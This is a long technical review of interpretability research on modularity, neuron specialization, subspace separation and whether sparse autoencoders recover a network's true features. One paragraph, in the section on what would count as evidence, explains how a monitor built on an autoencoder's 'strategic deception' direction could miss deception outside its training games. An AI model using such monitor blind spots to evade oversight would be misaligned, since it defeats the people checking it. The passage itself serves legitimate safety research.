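*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* reports that forcing a network into separate clusters lowered accuracy and left the modules without meaningful roles. Making modules compete for inputs kept accuracy close to that of an ordinary network and produced modules whose activity varied with the input's class.

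### Separate weights behind shared neurons

Two functions can also share neurons while relying on different weights. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) compare neurons to wires that carry information for whichever function uses them, so they look for modules among individual weights.

One method freezes a trained network and then trains a mask for one subtask, which keeps or deletes each weight. A penalty favors deleting as many weights as possible, and the surviving weights are the module for that subtask. Reversing the mask deletes the module and keeps the rest of the network, which tests whether anything else depends on the module.

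In one experiment, a network received four numbers, a, b, c and d, and had to output a + b and c + d, both modulo 100. When the network was recurrent, meaning that it processed its input over several time steps, deleting the weights for a + b reduced accuracy on a + b to 2% and left c + d at 100%. Deleting the weights for c + d reduced accuracy on c + d to 2% and left a + b at 99%. This is an almost perfect double dissociation, although the network was not trained to be modular.

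Csordás and colleagues found that a network trained to do two separate additions hardly shared any weights between them, although it could have used the same weights for both. In another experiment, networks that had to add or multiply the same two numbers shared weights near the inputs and outputs but used more separate ones in between. Across the experiments, sharing depended more on whether two tasks used the same inputs and outputs than on whether they required the same operation.

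This matters for the hope that modules make networks easier to understand. An engineer would write one addition routine and use it twice, so a reader would only have to understand it once. Someone studying this network would have to work out two circuits before discovering they do the same thing.

Csordás and colleagues also found weights in image networks that mattered mainly for a single class, whereas Hod and colleagues found almost no class-specific groups of neurons. The two studies used different networks, so their results are not directly comparable, but they are what we would expect if functions share neurons but not weights. A mask alone is weak evidence for a module, because a search for masks can find a working subnetwork even among random weights, so deleting the module is a stronger test.

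### When single neurons specialize

None of these experiments explains why neurons specialize in some networks and not in others. In *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) answer this exactly for a simple case. A layer must store several variables, called sources, and has more neurons than sources. Each neuron's activity is a weighted sum of the sources plus a constant, and cannot be negative. A linear readout must recover every source perfectly. The best code is the one that meets these conditions with the least energy, measured by the squared activities and weights.

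The constants that keep neurons' activities from going negative determine whether mixing saves energy. Suppose x and y are uncorrelated, have a mean of zero and range from −1 to 1. Two specialized neurons could have the activities x + 1 and y + 1. Their energy use, measured as average squared activity, would add up to Var(x) + Var(y) + 2. A single mixed neuron with the activity x + y + b would use Var(x) + Var(y) + b². The two specialized neurons therefore use less energy if b² is greater than 2.

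How large b must be depends on the lowest value of x + y, which depends on which combinations of x and y occur. The table compares three shapes, with the data spread evenly over each.

| Possible values of (x, y) | Lowest x + y | b² | Cheaper code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square with corners at (±1, ±1) | −2 | 4 | Specialized |
| Disc of radius 1 | −1.41 | 2 | Equal |
| Diamond with corners at (±1, 0) and (0, ±1) | −1 | 1 | Mixed |

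The two variables have the same ranges in all three cases and are always uncorrelated, but the cases differ in whether both variables can be at their lowest at the same time. This can happen in the square, so a mixed neuron needs a large constant to cover it, even though it may hardly ever occur. Mixing requires a smaller constant in the diamond, where the two lows can't coincide.

Dorrell and colleagues prove a general version. Measure each source s from its mean, and choose its sign so that its minimum is no further from zero than its maximum. Every neuron in the best code then depends on a single source if and only if every mixture w of two or more sources satisfies

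(min w·s)² + Σ wⱼwₖ⟨sⱼsₖ⟩ > Σ (wⱼ min sⱼ)².

The minimum is over the data, the angle brackets denote an average, and the first sum runs over all ordered pairs of different sources. The left side is the penalty for mixing, adjusted for correlations, and the right side is the penalty for specialized neurons. If even one mixture violates the condition, the best code contains mixed neurons. If all the extreme combinations of the sources occur in the data, the neurons specialize even when the sources are correlated.

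The predictions held qualitatively in networks the proof doesn't cover. Dorrell and colleagues trained ReLU networks on pictures with a single lit pixel to report which region the pixel was in and where it was within that region. Neurons specialized in one question or the other only when training penalized activity and weights. Leaving extreme combinations out of the data reduced this specialization much more than adding correlations did.

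They also show how a specialized neuron can look polysemantic. They trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated, and each neuron followed one object. To a researcher who knew about only two of the objects, the neurons tracking the third would seem to respond to both. Some polysemantic neurons in larger networks might also represent a single variable that nobody has thought to measure.

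The theory assumes perfect recovery, so an extreme combination that occurs once in a million examples matters as much as a common one. If the readout may make small errors, very rare combinations don't affect the best code. The theory also requires more neurons than sources, so it doesn't cover superposition. It gives no reason to expect specialized neurons where activations can be negative, as in a tanh layer or a transformer's residual stream.

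### Three nested tests

Networks with tanh neurons had long seemed the clearest examples of networks without modules. In October 2026, Saha and colleagues revisited these networks and asked whether their functions separate in other coordinates.

Their recurrent networks had 256 neurons and learned 11 tasks that neuroscientists use to study decisions and memory. The main comparison was between two tasks with nothing in common. In one, the network receives a stimulus and must respond in the opposite direction. In the other, it receives two stimuli and must indicate which is stronger.

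The method learns a map that turns the 256 activations into new coordinates and divides these into three blocks, one for each of the two tasks and one for everything else. Training adjusts the map until a linear readout from each task's block can solve that task. The team then runs the original network on new trials. At every time step, they set one block to zero, convert the result back into neuron activations and let the network continue.

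Saha and colleagues run this test for each of their three grades of modularity, using first a map that only reorders the neurons, then a rotation, then a more general invertible map. Each kind of map includes the one before it, so the first kind that separates two functions shows how the network has arranged them.

To score a separation, they measure how much accuracy each task loses when its own block is removed (s₁ and s₂) and when the other task's block is removed (c₁ and c₂). The double dissociation index is

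DDI = max(0, min(s₁, s₂) − max(c₁, c₂)).

The index is high only if each removal greatly harms performance on the task it should affect and does little harm to the other. A network with one vital block that serves both tasks would score zero.

| Units removed | tanh | softplus |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| Blocks after a rotation | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Blocks after an invertible map | 0.47 | 0.70 |

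In the tanh networks, a search for better groups of neurons raised the first score only to 0.08. Someone who removed only neurons would have wrongly concluded that the networks used the same mechanisms for both tasks.

Softplus is a smooth version of ReLU whose output is always positive. Networks with softplus neurons separated the tasks even at the level of individual neurons, as we might expect from the theory of Dorrell and colleagues. This result doesn't test the theory, though, because the training loss that Saha and colleagues describe has no energy penalty.

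The softplus score drops from 0.73 to 0.70 when the search allows invertible maps instead of only rotations. The best invertible map can't score lower than the best rotation, so the search must sometimes miss the best map. A low score in these tests is therefore weaker evidence than a high one.

### Where rotation fails too

In a second experiment, networks saw moving coloured dots and had to report either the direction of motion or the colour, depending on a signal. Across ten tanh networks, the index was near zero both for groups of neurons and after a rotation, at every block size tried. Only a more general invertible map separated the two functions.

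| Removed | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion block | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour block | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Everything else | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The smaller of the two intended losses is 31.4 points and the larger side effect is 3.6 points, so the index is about 0.28. This is fairly high, because the highest possible score here is close to 0.37. Guessing gives 50%, so no removal is likely to lower accuracy by much more than 37 points.

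A rotation can fail to give the two subspaces separate coordinates because they are not at right angles. An invertible map can still do so by skewing the space. So a search limited to rotations, like Baker's search for a sparse Jacobian, could miss such modules.

The experiment also shows why it matters to remove parts and observe the effect. Saha and colleagues found the single direction that best predicted the strength of the motion, and it explained 77% of the variance. Removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so the network didn't depend on that direction even though it carried information about motion. The separation became clear only with blocks of about 15 to 20 dimensions.

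### Could the map have created the modules?

A flexible enough map might separate any two things, whether or not the network keeps them apart. Saha and colleagues ran several checks for this. In the motion and colour networks, maps trained on the real answers had an average index of 0.261, compared with 0.010 for maps trained on shuffled answers and 0.0009 for random maps with the same amount of stretching.

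The method also gave low scores to pairs of tasks that share a computation, as it should. Two tasks in the 11-task networks required the same comparison, one with a delay between the stimuli and one without. The pair's best index under any invertible map was 0.05 in softplus networks and zero in tanh networks. Another pair, which shared its core computation in a different way, also scored no higher than 0.05. This is good evidence that the high scores reflect something about the networks.

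The blocks may not be the network's own units, because the team chose the two functions in advance and trained the map to find them. Another pair of functions would give a different map, and each of its blocks might overlap both of the original ones. Even a perfect score wouldn't determine the axes within a 15-dimensional block, because rotating them doesn't change the result of setting the whole block to zero.

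Separating two functions is also far from fully decomposing a network. In the motion and colour networks, removing everything outside the two blocks lowered performance by about 15 points on each version of the task, so the rest of the network supported both. Saha and colleagues leave open how the rest is organized and whether their tests extend to more than two functions at a time.

### Vision and language models

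The evidence for larger models is weaker, because Saha and colleagues tested whether each subspace groups similar inputs together but did not remove anything from these models.

For vision models, they rendered photographs in the styles of paintings, then trained one subspace to group pictures by scene and another to group them by style. With an invertible map, a picture's nearest neighbours in the style subspace of the Swin-Base transformer shared its style 16 times as often as its nearest neighbours in the content subspace did. The ratio was 7 with a rotation and only 1.1 with groups of neurons. Most other vision models gave similar results, but in the ResNet family even an invertible map separated style and content only weakly.

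In language models, the goal was to separate grammar and meaning into two subspaces. One test hid a sentence with the same grammatical structure as the original among 70 paraphrases of the original, and another hid one paraphrase among 70 sentences with the same structure. The table gives the scores for GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. A score of 0 means both subspaces found the hidden sentence equally often, and 1 means only the intended subspace found it.

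| Map | Grammar | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Invertible map | 0.95 | 0.79 |

Paraphrases often share words, so the subspace for meaning may partly be tracking vocabulary. The grammar result is more impressive because sentences with the same structure had few words in common. But both tests averaged activations over a whole sentence, and neither checked whether the model uses these subspaces when it generates text. The direction that predicted motion so well could also have passed such a test.

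### What this does to the five views

Some evidence still supports the view that groups of neurons carry separate functions. In softplus networks, neurons alone were enough to separate two unrelated tasks. But looking for groups of neurons can no longer count as a general method for separating functions. Decades of results in which neurons failed to separate two functions are also now harder to interpret, because few of those studies tried other coordinates.

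A change of coordinates can reveal hidden modules, as proponents of the view that a network has its own basis claimed. But the modules that Saha and colleagues found are whole subspaces, and identifying a subspace doesn't identify any particular axes within it. Their results therefore don't establish that the network has a true basis.

Supporters of superposition can accept these results too. A 256-dimensional layer has plenty of room for two 15-dimensional blocks, so these experiments don't test what happens when a network runs out of dimensions. A single grammar block could also contain thousands of overlapping features.

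The double addition experiment is the best early evidence for the view based on weights, because it separated two functions by deleting weights directly. Saha and colleagues' blocks show where the results of a computation lie but not which weights produce them. These findings weaken one reason for training networks to be modular, the belief that ordinary networks are hopelessly tangled. They also suggest that a penalty on links between groups of neurons may separate the wrong things.

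### A decisive test for language models

As a next step for vision models, Saha and colleagues propose removing the content subspace and checking whether the model stops recognizing objects but can still judge textures. A language model would need the same kind of test with many more functions. Researchers could first list perhaps 50 abilities, such as matching verbs to subjects, adding numbers, recalling capital cities and translating from French. They would then learn one map that gives each ability its own block, remove the blocks one at a time while the model runs on new text, and measure all 50 abilities each time.

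The result would be a 50-by-50 table. If the abilities are separate, the large losses will lie on the diagonal and the rest of the table will be close to zero. Related abilities should interfere with each other, as the overlapping tasks did. Repeating the experiment with groups of neurons, sparse autoencoder features and pieces of the weights would show which kind of part separates the abilities most cleanly for the same amount of damage. Random maps and shuffled labels would again serve as controls.

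Adding more abilities would then test superposition. A layer with 4,096 dimensions has room for at most 273 independent blocks of 15 dimensions. If the abilities can still be separated cleanly when their number is close to that limit, subspaces describe the layer well. If separation fails at a much smaller number, even though each pair can be separated on its own, the abilities probably overlap, and no single change of coordinates will separate them all.

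This would still test only the functions on the researchers' list. A stricter test would identify candidate parts using ordinary text without labels, and only then measure what each part does. If removing a candidate part usually harmed only a narrow and predictable set of abilities, the researchers' choice of functions could not have produced the modules.

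## Is there one true set of features?

Saha and colleagues separated two functions into blocks of about 15 dimensions, but their method did not pick out particular directions inside a block. Many researchers hope to go further and list every feature in a model, then check the list, for example to confirm that the model will never lie. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out that this plan seems to presuppose a single objective decomposition of the network.

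### Four claims in one

People who speak of a network's true features usually mean that the features exist in the network whatever method the analyst uses, and that the set of features is unique, complete and atomic. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it has the last three properties.

| Claim | Meaning | How it could fail |
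|---|---|---|
| Existence | The network computes with these units | The units come from the method or the data |
| Uniqueness | No other set describes the network as well | Several sets do equally well |
| Completeness | The set includes everything the network uses | Some of the computation uses none of the units |
| Atomicity | No unit divides into simpler ones | "Blue square" divides into "blue" and "square" |

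A set can have some of these properties without the others. The primes below 100 are an incomplete list of primes, but every number on the list is prime. A plane has infinitely many bases, and each is complete. So evidence against one claim may not count against the other three.

### Computation without features

Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in 2024 against what he called the strong feature hypothesis. He accepted that networks represent many things as directions, but he doubted that a long enough list of directions, each with a meaning people can understand, would describe everything a network does.

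His main argument comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A chess program may prefer one move to another because it has searched many moves ahead. The preference is real, but no single part of the program has to represent the reason for it. Features also can't explain everything, because something has to compute them. If a network recognizes Arabic by switching on an Arabic feature, we still need to explain how it determines when to switch that feature on, and we can't do that with an endless chain of further features.

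A defender of one true set of features can reply that a computer program consists of variables and instructions, and that features correspond only to the variables. On this view, Smith's argument shows that a list of features can't be a full explanation, but there could still be one correct list.

Smith also doubted that we can interpret features one at a time. A loop counter is a useful variable in a program, but it corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. In small language models, he found autoencoder features that, in one circuit, seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural, but the texts that most strongly activated them suggested a narrower meaning. A feature's meaning may therefore depend on which circuit uses it.

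### Regions instead of directions

Another challenge is based on polytopes, the flat-sided regions of input space within which a ReLU network is linear. On the polytope account, the same direction can have different effects in different regions, so a list of directions leaves out something essential.

Suppose t measures how far an activation extends along some direction, and the next layers compute ReLU(t) − 2 ReLU(t − 1). The result is 0.5 when t is 0.5 and 1 when t is 1, but 0 when t is 2, so doubling the feature from 1 to 2 removes its effect. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that trained networks have features of this kind, whose meaning depends on their size.

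The polytopes themselves would make a poor list of units, since 100 ReLU neurons allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ of them. The account is more useful as a warning that directions alone may not be enough.

### Features with a shape

Some properties need more than one direction to represent. Earlier work found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found similar curves and surfaces for ages, temperatures and colours in Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved an activation gradually from the centre of the "Wednesday" examples to the centre of the "Thursday" ones, the model's answers changed smoothly, which is some evidence that the model uses the shape. In vision models, Goodfire reports that most of the concepts it found have several dimensions.

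A curved feature can make the choice of directions arbitrary. Suppose a network represents hue, the position of a colour on the colour wheel, as a point on a circle. An autoencoder could describe the circle with three directions 120 degrees apart, because any point in the plane is a sum of two neighbouring directions in positive amounts. A second autoencoder could find the same three directions rotated by 60 degrees. If the hues are spread evenly, both are equally accurate and equally sparse. But each direction in one has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the nearest direction in the other, and researchers usually require 0.7 to count two features as the same. By that standard the two autoencoders share no features, although they describe the same circle.

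Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes three ways autoencoders cover such shapes. They can give each small piece of the curve its own feature, use a few shared features for the whole curve, or mix the two, with many features covering overlapping stretches. The second is the easiest to interpret, but Goodfire's researchers found the mixture in real networks.

These results count against the idea that the true units are single directions, but true units may still exist, because the whole circle could be one.

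### What each autoencoder assumes

Hindupur and colleagues show that each type of autoencoder can find only features with a certain geometry. A feature in a standard ReLU autoencoder switches on when a weighted sum passes a threshold, so it covers everything on one side of a flat boundary. A TopK autoencoder keeps the k strongest features for each input and sets the rest to zero. This makes its boundaries more flexible, but every input gets the same number of features, however complicated the input is.

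Hindupur and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which clusters of points stood for concepts. A feature got a perfect score of 1 if it responded to every point in a concept and to no others. The best ReLU features scored 1 on a concept that a flat boundary could separate from the others, and at most about 0.5 on a concept that no flat boundary could separate. In a second test, five concepts had between 6 and 126 dimensions. The TopK autoencoder explained 80% of the variance in a concept only if k was larger than the concept's number of dimensions.

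They also designed an autoencoder that avoids both problems by measuring distances to learned points. It scored 1 on both concepts in the first test, but it makes its own assumption, that distance separates concepts. This is strong evidence that no current autoencoder can simply read off a network's features. It is weaker evidence about whether true features exist, because flawed autoencoders could disagree even if a network had true features.

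### Choosing the simplest description

People who believe in true features can define them without mentioning autoencoders. In Bushnaq's view, the right units are the ones that make the network's interactions simplest. In the two-neuron layer, the next layer needs four connections if we use the neurons and two if we use the rotated coordinates, so by this standard the rotated coordinates are the better units. This comparison doesn't depend on what people find readable.

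The criterion also rules out some bad dictionaries. With enough features, an autoencoder could give each training text its own feature. This dictionary would be as sparse as possible, but a description of how its features affect the next layer would be enormous.

However, there isn't always a single simplest description. If the next layer used only the combined size √(a² + b²), every pair of perpendicular axes would give an equally simple description. The plane would be a true unit of the network, but the choice of axes within it would be a matter of convention. The length of a description also depends on the terms it can use. For example, a circle has a short description in terms of angles but a long one if only straight directions are allowed.

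### One elephant or fifty attributes?

Bushnaq uses a thought experiment to argue that a network's features need not form a dictionary. Suppose a network represents 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional space that also has one direction for each of 50 attributes, such as size. The direction for "elephant" is then a weighted sum of the attribute directions. Some later circuits read the elephant direction to recall facts about elephants, while others read the size direction. This makes it unclear whether "elephant" is a feature or only a bundle of attributes.

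A version with two attributes shows the difficulty. Let size and greyness be perpendicular axes, and let the elephant direction be (0.8, 0.6). When an elephant appears, the activation is (0.8, 0.6), and later circuits can read an elephant value of 1, a size of 0.8 and a greyness of 0.6. But adding all three directions in those amounts gives (1.6, 1.2), twice the real activation. An autoencoder has to rebuild the activation by adding up its features, so it can't give all three their correct values. The sparsity penalty is λ for the elephant alone and 1.4λ for the two attributes, so the autoencoder would use only the elephant feature and set size and greyness to zero.

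*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes two claims. The first is that activations are built by adding up feature directions, and the second is that later layers can read each feature with a weighted sum. In Bushnaq's network, the second claim holds for all 1,050 features, but the first does not.

We can test the example against the simplicity criterion by counting the numbers needed to describe the connections. Suppose either one or ten circuits read each animal and each attribute. A description with both kinds of unit needs 50,000 numbers to define the animals in terms of the attributes, but after that each circuit needs only one connection.

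| Units in the description | One circuit each | Ten circuits each |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes only | 50,050 | 500,500 |
| Animals only | 51,000 | 510,000 |
| Both | 51,050 | 60,500 |

If only one circuit uses each direction, treating "elephant" as a unit doesn't shorten the description. If ten circuits use each direction, a description with both kinds of unit is about eight times shorter than the others. So the answer depends on how often the network reuses the direction, which researchers could measure.

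In the discussion that followed, a critic objected that such a network cannot represent an elephant apart from its attributes, and so could not tell an elephant from a rabbit with the same attributes. Bushnaq accepted the first point but not all of the second. He replied that the network can still add a few attributes to the rabbit direction, and the circuits that store facts about rabbits would still respond. He also argued that an animal's direction is special if some circuits respond specifically to it.

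An experiment could check for such circuits. Suppose one outputs ReLU(e − 0.9), where e is the elephant reading. The full elephant has a reading of 1, so the output is 0.1. Its size alone gives a reading of 0.64 and its greyness alone gives 0.36, so each produces an output of zero, and the response to the whole exceeds the sum of the responses to the parts. Researchers could add attributes to a real network's activations, first separately and then together, and repeat this with random mixtures as a control. If only the elephant mixture produced a response greater than the sum of the separate responses, it would be hard to dismiss the elephant feature as a bundle of attributes.

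### Are the dictionaries complete and atomic?

Leask and colleagues trained eight autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features. To compare two of them, they moved features from the larger into the smaller, a method they call stitching. A feature that improved the smaller autoencoder's reconstructions contained new information. If adding a feature made the reconstructions worse, the smaller autoencoder already had something similar, which the new feature had to replace.

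When the dictionary grew from 768 to 1,536 features, 657 features were new, meaning they had a cosine similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller dictionary. Such features tended to help. One responded to the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the smaller autoencoder's error was 0.59 higher than usual, while the larger one's was only 0.29 higher. The smaller dictionary was therefore missing something, rather than just representing the right features roughly. Nobody has found a size at which new features stop appearing, though these results don't show that every dictionary must be incomplete.

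Larger dictionaries have a different problem. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes with six perpendicular directions. A small autoencoder can learn these six features and represent a blue square with two of them. A large one can learn all nine colour-shape combinations and represent the blue square with one. If each direction has length 1, the sparsity penalty is 2λ for "blue" plus "square" but only 1.41λ for "blue square", so the penalty favours merging features that the network keeps separate.

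To look for such mergers, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, a meta-autoencoder, on the 49,152 feature directions of the first. It described each direction as a sum of about four out of 2,304 simpler ones. The parts of the Albert Einstein direction included ones for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words that start with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the original feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

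This shows that many autoencoder features have internal structure. It is weaker evidence that the network uses them as compounds, because the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The elephant example gives another reason for caution, since later circuits can use a direction as a whole even when it is a sum of others.

### Do two training runs agree?

If an autoencoder finds features that are in the network, a second one with a different random start should find them too. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order and matched their features one to one. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its match. In the small model Pythia 160M, 42% of 32,768 features were shared, and in Llama 3 8B, 30% of 131,000 were. Across nine runs on Pythia, about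 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of the unmatched features had clear meanings, so a single run misses features that people would want to know about. Agreement fell as dictionaries grew, rose with longer training, and was higher for ReLU autoencoders than for TopK ones. These effects may explain some earlier, more encouraging reports. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), for example, described its training runs as robust after a comparison of two random starts. Paulo and Belrose note that studies that found over 90% agreement on GPT-2 used smaller dictionaries and ReLU.

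Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied which features fail to reappear when an autoencoder is retrained. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on a layer of GPT-2 and calculated how often each feature had a match in the other 95 runs. The average was about 75%, higher than in the earlier study partly because they compared only the decoder directions. Most features had a match in either almost all of the other runs or almost none.

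The unstable features mattered less. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and often responded to spelling or punctuation. Removing them harmed the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable features, even though the smaller number roughly offset the stable features' higher activity.

The unstable features also came from a similar part of activation space in every run. A simple classifier trained to tell stable from unstable directions in one run did almost as well on another. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that different runs produce different axes within a shared subspace, as in the colour wheel example. But by their measure this subspace has the equivalent of roughly 450 to 500 of the layer's 768 dimensions, so it would overlap heavily with any other subspace of that size. The classifier's performance is therefore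 better evidence of a shared subspace than the overlap is.

Even if different runs found the same features, that would not prove the features are true. PCA gives the same directions every time, but in most networks nobody thinks those directions are the units of the computation.

### Tests with known features

The tests so far compare autoencoders with each other, since nobody knows the correct features for a language model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, created artificial activations with known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them. They then gave four types of autoencoder the correct number of features and the correct average number active at once.

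In the more realistic version, some features were thousands of times as common as others. The autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance, which researchers would normally take as a good sign. But three of the four types recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common ones. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. Another type, in the same setting, explained about two thirds of the variance but recovered three of the 3,200 features.

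These results show that a good reconstruction doesn't imply the right features. They also weaken some of the sceptics' evidence. Most autoencoders missed the true set of features even though one existed by construction, so the fact that they find different sets in language models can't show that there is no true set.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping part of each autoencoder random. In one version they fixed the feature directions at random values, and in another they fixed the encoder at random values. In a third, milder version, each feature direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

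| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted edits to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

So the usual scores hardly distinguish learned features from partly random ones. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a similar warning from earlier work, which found that autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights still produced features with plausible explanations. The milder version is less random than it sounds, because with 73,728 directions in 2,304 dimensions, the direction closest to any chosen target can reach a cosine of about 0.68 with that target within the allowed movement. Some of the milder version's features may therefore have been fairly good approximations of real ones.

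### When theory guarantees recovery

Mathematicians have worked out when a sparse description is unique. Suppose each activation is exactly a sum of at most k directions from a known dictionary, and let μ be the largest cosine between any two of the directions, ignoring signs. The sparsest description is then unique if

μ < 1/(2k − 1).

In the triangle of three features in two dimensions, μ is 1/2. The limit on μ is 1 for k = 1 and 1/3 for k = 2, so the theory guarantees the right answer only when one feature is active at a time. Bhalla and colleagues use the same condition for curved features. If k of the dictionary's directions span the subspace that contains the curve, and the reconstruction is accurate enough, an ideal sparse decoder will use those k directions for every point on the curve.

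Real autoencoders are far outside this limit. With 64 active features, as in the GPT-2 experiment, μ would have to be below 0.008, but the pairwise cosines of 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions cannot all be below about 0.035.

A different theorem applies when the dictionary is unknown, and it has a weaker condition. Suppose each example uses at most k features, any 2k of the feature directions are linearly independent, and the data contain enough examples of enough combinations of features. Then any other dictionary of the same size that describes every example with at most k features must be the same one, apart from the order and scale of the features. Random directions meet the independence requirement as long as 2k is no larger than the number of dimensions. The artificial data had about 20 active features in 100 dimensions, so they met it easily. The true features were therefore identifiable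 in principle, and the autoencoders missed them either because of how they search or because rare features appeared in too few examples.

Both guarantees assume that activations are exact sums of a few directions, but curved features and the elephant example call this into question. The guarantees also concern the best description of the activations, whose units may not be the ones the network computes with.

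### Splitting and the weights

Parameter decomposition might avoid some of these problems. Its adversarial version, VPD, requires that the unimportant pieces can be on or off in any combination, which should stop it from splitting one broad piece into several narrow ones.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* tested this by varying the number of available pieces from half to four times the original number. VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces each time, with about the same sparsity and accuracy. The number of features in transcoders, by contrast, grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. The team also measured the share of units in a small decomposition that had more than one close match in a decomposition with eight times the capacity. This share was 57.0% for per-layer transcoders and 2.7% for VPD. This is the best evidence so far that a method can determine the number of units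 by itself.

VPD did not find the same pieces every time. The team ran it from different random starts and matched each direction in one run to the closest direction in another. The average cosine was 0.52 for the directions that the pieces read and 0.48 for those they write, compared with 0.13 before training. Transcoders trained in the usual way reached 0.81, but those trained on the model's final output, as VPD is, reached only 0.44. The VPD team suspects that networks are so degenerate that many decompositions may be equally faithful.

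### Modules without features, and features without modules

The search for modules does not imply a search for true features, or vice versa, although many researchers treat the two as one project. Suppose two consecutive layers each divide into two blocks of dimensions, and a matrix B holds the weights that connect the first block of one layer to the second block of the next. Rotating the axes within each block changes the individual entries of B but not the sum of their squares, so we can use that sum to measure how strongly the modules interact without deciding what the features inside them are. A block can still be a module if its true units are curves or if several sets of axes are equally good.

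A network can also have a unique set of features and no modules. For example, two consecutive layers might each have 100 neurons, with each neuron representing exactly one feature, and every feature in the second layer might depend on all 100 features in the first to a similar degree. The features would be clear, but all 10,000 interactions between them would matter, so they couldn't be grouped into separate modules.

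So disagreement between autoencoders is not evidence that a network lacks modules, and a perfect dictionary would not by itself provide modules. In practice, the question of which features to use and the question of whether a network is modular still affect each other. An analyst has to choose the nodes of an interaction graph, and poorly chosen nodes can hide existing modules, as the neurons did in the two-neuron layer.

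### What would count as evidence

Even if every run produced the same dictionary, it might describe the data instead of the network. The forum post *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features …* gives the example of a language model trained on text without Wikipedia. An autoencoder trained on that model's activations on text that includes Wikipedia would probably find a feature for Wikipedia's citation style, even though the model had never learned one.

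Mistaking a pattern in the data for a feature the model uses could matter for safety. Suppose an autoencoder trained on games finds a direction for strategic deception, but only because the examples of deception in those games happen to lie close together. The model may instead rely on a broader feature for power dynamics. A monitor that tracked only the deception direction could miss deception outside those games.

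The post proposes a test in which a researcher must tell five real features from five invented ones with similar properties, using the model's weights and perhaps a single prompt, but not the dataset. A random guess would have a 1 in 252 chance of sorting all ten correctly. Toy models pass this test because their weights are visibly adjusted to the feature directions. Larger networks might pass too if they suppress noise around their features in a way they don't around arbitrary directions, as some theories of computation in superposition predict.

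Agreement between methods with different assumptions would be stronger evidence than agreement between two runs of one method. Suppose an autoencoder and a parameter decomposition found the same units in one model, the number of units stopped growing even when there was room for more, and the units passed the test with invented features. The match would then be hard to explain unless the network computed with those units. So far, VPD meets only the second condition.

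Evidence against a true set is harder to get. Researchers would first need a method that reliably recovers known features, including rare and curved ones, from networks built to contain them. If that method then found many different but equally simple sets of features in a language model, sceptics would have a strong case that there is no single true set.

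## Do separable parts make a network understandable to people?

In the last step of the argument for modularity, a person describes each part of the network and combines the descriptions. This step can fail even if the network has one correct set of parts and every part works separately. Hod and colleagues define a network as locally specialized only if groups of its neurons perform subtasks that people can comprehend. Their automatic tests of importance and coherence could not check this, because a group can pass both tests without anyone being able to say what it computes.

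### Parts with no short description

Suppose a module receives 20 yes-or-no signals from the rest of the network and sends back one. This narrow interface makes it easy to separate. But it has 2²⁰ possible inputs, about a million, and it could give either answer to each, so there are 2 to the power of 1,048,576 possible modules. With an alphabet of 30 characters, there are only about 2⁴⁹¹ sentences of 100 characters, so almost none of these modules has a description that short. Describing a typical one takes about as much space as listing all its answers.

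Training tends to favour rules that work for many inputs, and such rules often have short descriptions, so the modules it produces may be easier to understand than arbitrary ones. But Filan and colleagues found that networks that memorized random labels, which follow no rule, were about as clusterable as networks that learned digits.

In the 2022 exchange about dog heads and car fronts, Bushnaq was fairly optimistic that the concepts of more general networks would match human ones more closely in many domains, because concepts that work only in familiar situations fail in new ones. His critic doubted this because useful features might always outnumber the available dimensions. Bushnaq also worried that superhuman systems would find concepts that work better than ours. If he is right about both, networks might be easiest to understand at some intermediate level of ability. The experiments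 described below all used small models, so they can't settle the question.

### Too many parts to follow

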